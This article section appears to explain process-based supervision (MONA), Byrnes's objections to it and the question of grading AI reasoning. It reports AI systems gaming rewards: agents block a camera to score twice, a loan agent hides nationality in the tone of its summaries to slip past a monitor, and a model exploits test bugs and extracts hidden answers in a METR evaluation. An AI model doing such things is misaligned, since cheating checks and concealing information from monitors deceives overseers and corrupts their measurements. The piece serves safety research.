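Go has an exact reward, so a high score there is good evidence for a strategy even if nobody understands it. Where the reward is flawed, an opaque strategy with a high score may be brilliant, or it may have reached a situation in which the reward no longer measures what people want. An overseer who doesn't understand the strategy often can't tell which. If a good opaque strategy brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 9, letting the agent learn such strategies is worthwhile on average only if more than 90% of them are good.

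For the same reason, the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they expect developers can detect and correct. They propose it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Noisy, learned and outcome-based approval

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. They calculated ideal approval from a policy that behaved as intended, then added random noise.

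Better approval made the intended behaviour more consistent. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, which made the camera trick more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could perform well without hacking at some planning horizon. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all. Random noise affects familiar and unfamiliar actions alike, so these results don't show what happens when an overseer consistently undervalues unfamiliar ones.

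Approval based on actual results did more damage. In another task, an agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent's reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

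Ordinary training exceeded this limit. The agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which conveyed the forbidden information without the monitor detecting it. MONA stayed near 0.4. But when the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary.

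MONA therefore rules out step labels based on outcomes, including completion labels like Math-Shepherd's. A verifier trained on such labels may narrow a policy without providing MONA's protection.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with two trained classifiers. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

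| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original contrast, using results that the MONA researchers had released. The third comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent neither hacked nor did the task in about 88% of episodes. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect too little training. Most configurations also had only one run. Learning to predict hacking requires examples in which someone has already identified it, although MONA's appeal is that overseers don't need to recognise every trick.

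### Byrnes's case against the restriction

Steven Byrnes examined an earlier version of the same proposal in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He agrees that it would avoid rewarding an agent for gaining power through its real-world actions, but expects it to make advanced systems far less capable.

Byrnes's first objection is that the agent is rewarded only for proposing a next step that looks good to an auditor, not for advancing the project. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the work can't easily tell it from many other reasonable-sounding questions. Byrnes argues that the auditor must pick the one useful proposal out of 1,000 or even 1,000,000 that look similar, which is much harder than confirming that a proposal makes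 sense.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the auditor approves every useful proposal and 1% of the useless ones. The auditor then approves about ten useless proposals for each useful one, so only 9% of approved proposals are useful. If one proposal in a million is useful, that share falls to 0.01%.

These figures assume that the agent starts with no preference for useful proposals. If a pretrained model already makes a useful proposal 20% of the time, 96% of the proposals the same auditor approves are useful. Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn mainly through reinforcement learning, and says readers who expect something different may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

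He also argues that the agent will be poor at choosing actions to gain information. Suppose the agent estimates from its earlier work that there is a 5% chance the bolts are too brittle, a fault that would cost $100,000 to fix later. An email costing $100 of staff time would reveal the fault early enough to avoid that expense, so sending it is worth about $5,000. An auditor who doesn't know about the earlier work and puts the chance at 0.05% would value the email at $50 and reject it.

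Finally, the agent won't take good actions whose rationale people can't follow, since the auditor has no grounds to approve them. Byrnes concedes that thorough, time-consuming audits with help from AI would reduce this problem, though he doubts they would eliminate it. He also says that the approach might not hold back the systems of the time, and might even improve them, and that his objections may have good answers he hasn't found.

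More thorough audits also have a drawback, since they come closer to repeating the whole project. Both sides consider having the agent explain its proposals, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can encourage single-step hacking, and Byrnes expects the explanations to drift towards manipulation. A stronger forecaster could approve methods that the overseer doesn't understand, but it might also approve a trick. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market could notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

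### Auditing actions and scoring solutions

Scoring a mathematical solution is easier than auditing real-world actions. The verifier has the problem and all the earlier steps, which is usually most of the context it needs. It can also judge whether a step is valid without seeing the later steps. An auditor reviewing an email to a supplier has to judge whether the email will be useful, because an email is neither valid nor invalid.

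The objections still apply where a verifier scores steps for usefulness, as PRM800K's top label did. For example, a model might work out the case a = 3 to see which roots survive, and the verifier might give this exploratory step little credit. But the result appears a few lines later, where the same verifier can read it.

Waiting for the final result is also much safer in mathematics than in real-world tasks. A wrong solution does no damage until someone relies on it, but we can only see the result of a real-world action by letting it happen. The case for using forecasts instead of results is therefore weaker for a competition problem with a known answer than for an agent that sends emails or spends money.

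MONA also leaves more freedom within each step than a line-by-line verifier does. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. If a policy writes a whole solution before receiving either, that solution is one step, and MONA does not restrict the method used in it. In the version Byrnes discusses, an agent could think for five hours without anyone seeing its reasoning, as long as it had no contact with the outside world and submitted its proposed action for approval. It could use unfamiliar reasoning to find an action whose merits people understand.

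### Does step scoring cost anything?

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their large process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than a scorer trained on outcomes did.

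"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared step labels with whole-solution labels by training smaller scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label. A large process reward model (PRM) labelled each step for the first set and each whole solution for the second, and the third set was labelled by checking final answers. Step labels produced the best scorer at every dataset size. The PRM's whole-solution labels worked better than final-answer labels because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

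This result doesn't answer Byrnes, because the PRM only ranked finished solutions. A low score for an unusual method never made the solution-writing model less likely to use it. Several later runs trained policies on step scores and beat outcome-only training, but the successful designs usually kept an outcome reward, which MONA deliberately removes.

MONA's test-writing experiment is a closer comparison, and there too the restriction improved performance. The MONA agent wrote better code than the agent trained in the ordinary way because the ordinary reward was flawed. In Go, where the reward is exact, the same restriction would probably have prevented AlphaGo's move 37. How much performance a model loses or gains by keeping to understood methods therefore depends heavily on how well its outcome reward measures the task.

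### When the unexpected method is a cheat

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much a flawed outcome measure can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often succeeded by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

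| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

Counting cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long as counting it as failure. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it believed the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It also cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

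These figures show that cheating can look like remarkable ability when the checker checks only whether the tests pass. If a developer used such a checker as the reward, training would reinforce cheating like any other successful method. The figures describe a finished model, so they don't show which rewards led it to cheat.

The exploits in intermediate submissions resemble the multi-step tricks that MONA targets, because revealing a test is useful only if a later submission uses the information. Like legitimate experiments, these exploits are steps taken to learn something, so an overseer who credited such steps only when the reason for them was clear would block the exploits along with some legitimate experiments.

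### Why OpenAI advises against grading reasoning

OpenAI now advises against grading a model's private reasoning to penalise plans to cheat. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for the safety documentation developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade the people or programs that monitor them. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

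The guideline treats reasoning as evidence about the model. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, a chain of thought may reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader also rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. For the same reason, METR commends OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. METR finds it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring could detect it.

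The loan experiment shows that a model can pass a monitor while its text carries forbidden information. It provides weaker evidence that penalties cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

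OpenAI has also reported departing from the guideline by mistake, when graders scored chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. So the harm from occasional grading may be small, though a grader that consistently penalised certain thoughts could have a larger effect.

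Without such grading, reasoning seems to stay fairly informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to make it meaningfully harder to predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Developers who accept this can gain some transparency without restricting the model's methods.

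The advice partly conflicts with OpenAI's earlier support for step scoring, which Lightman and colleagues valued partly because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. They scored the steps of the solution itself, whereas many current models reason at length in private before writing a solution.

A developer who follows the new guideline can't use an automated step verifier on the private reasoning, so a false rejection can't directly penalise an unfamiliar idea there. But the developer can still score the steps of the written solution. If a verifier keeps rejecting solutions that solve for *a*, that method may disappear from the private reasoning too, because the same network produces both texts and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to the accepted solution.
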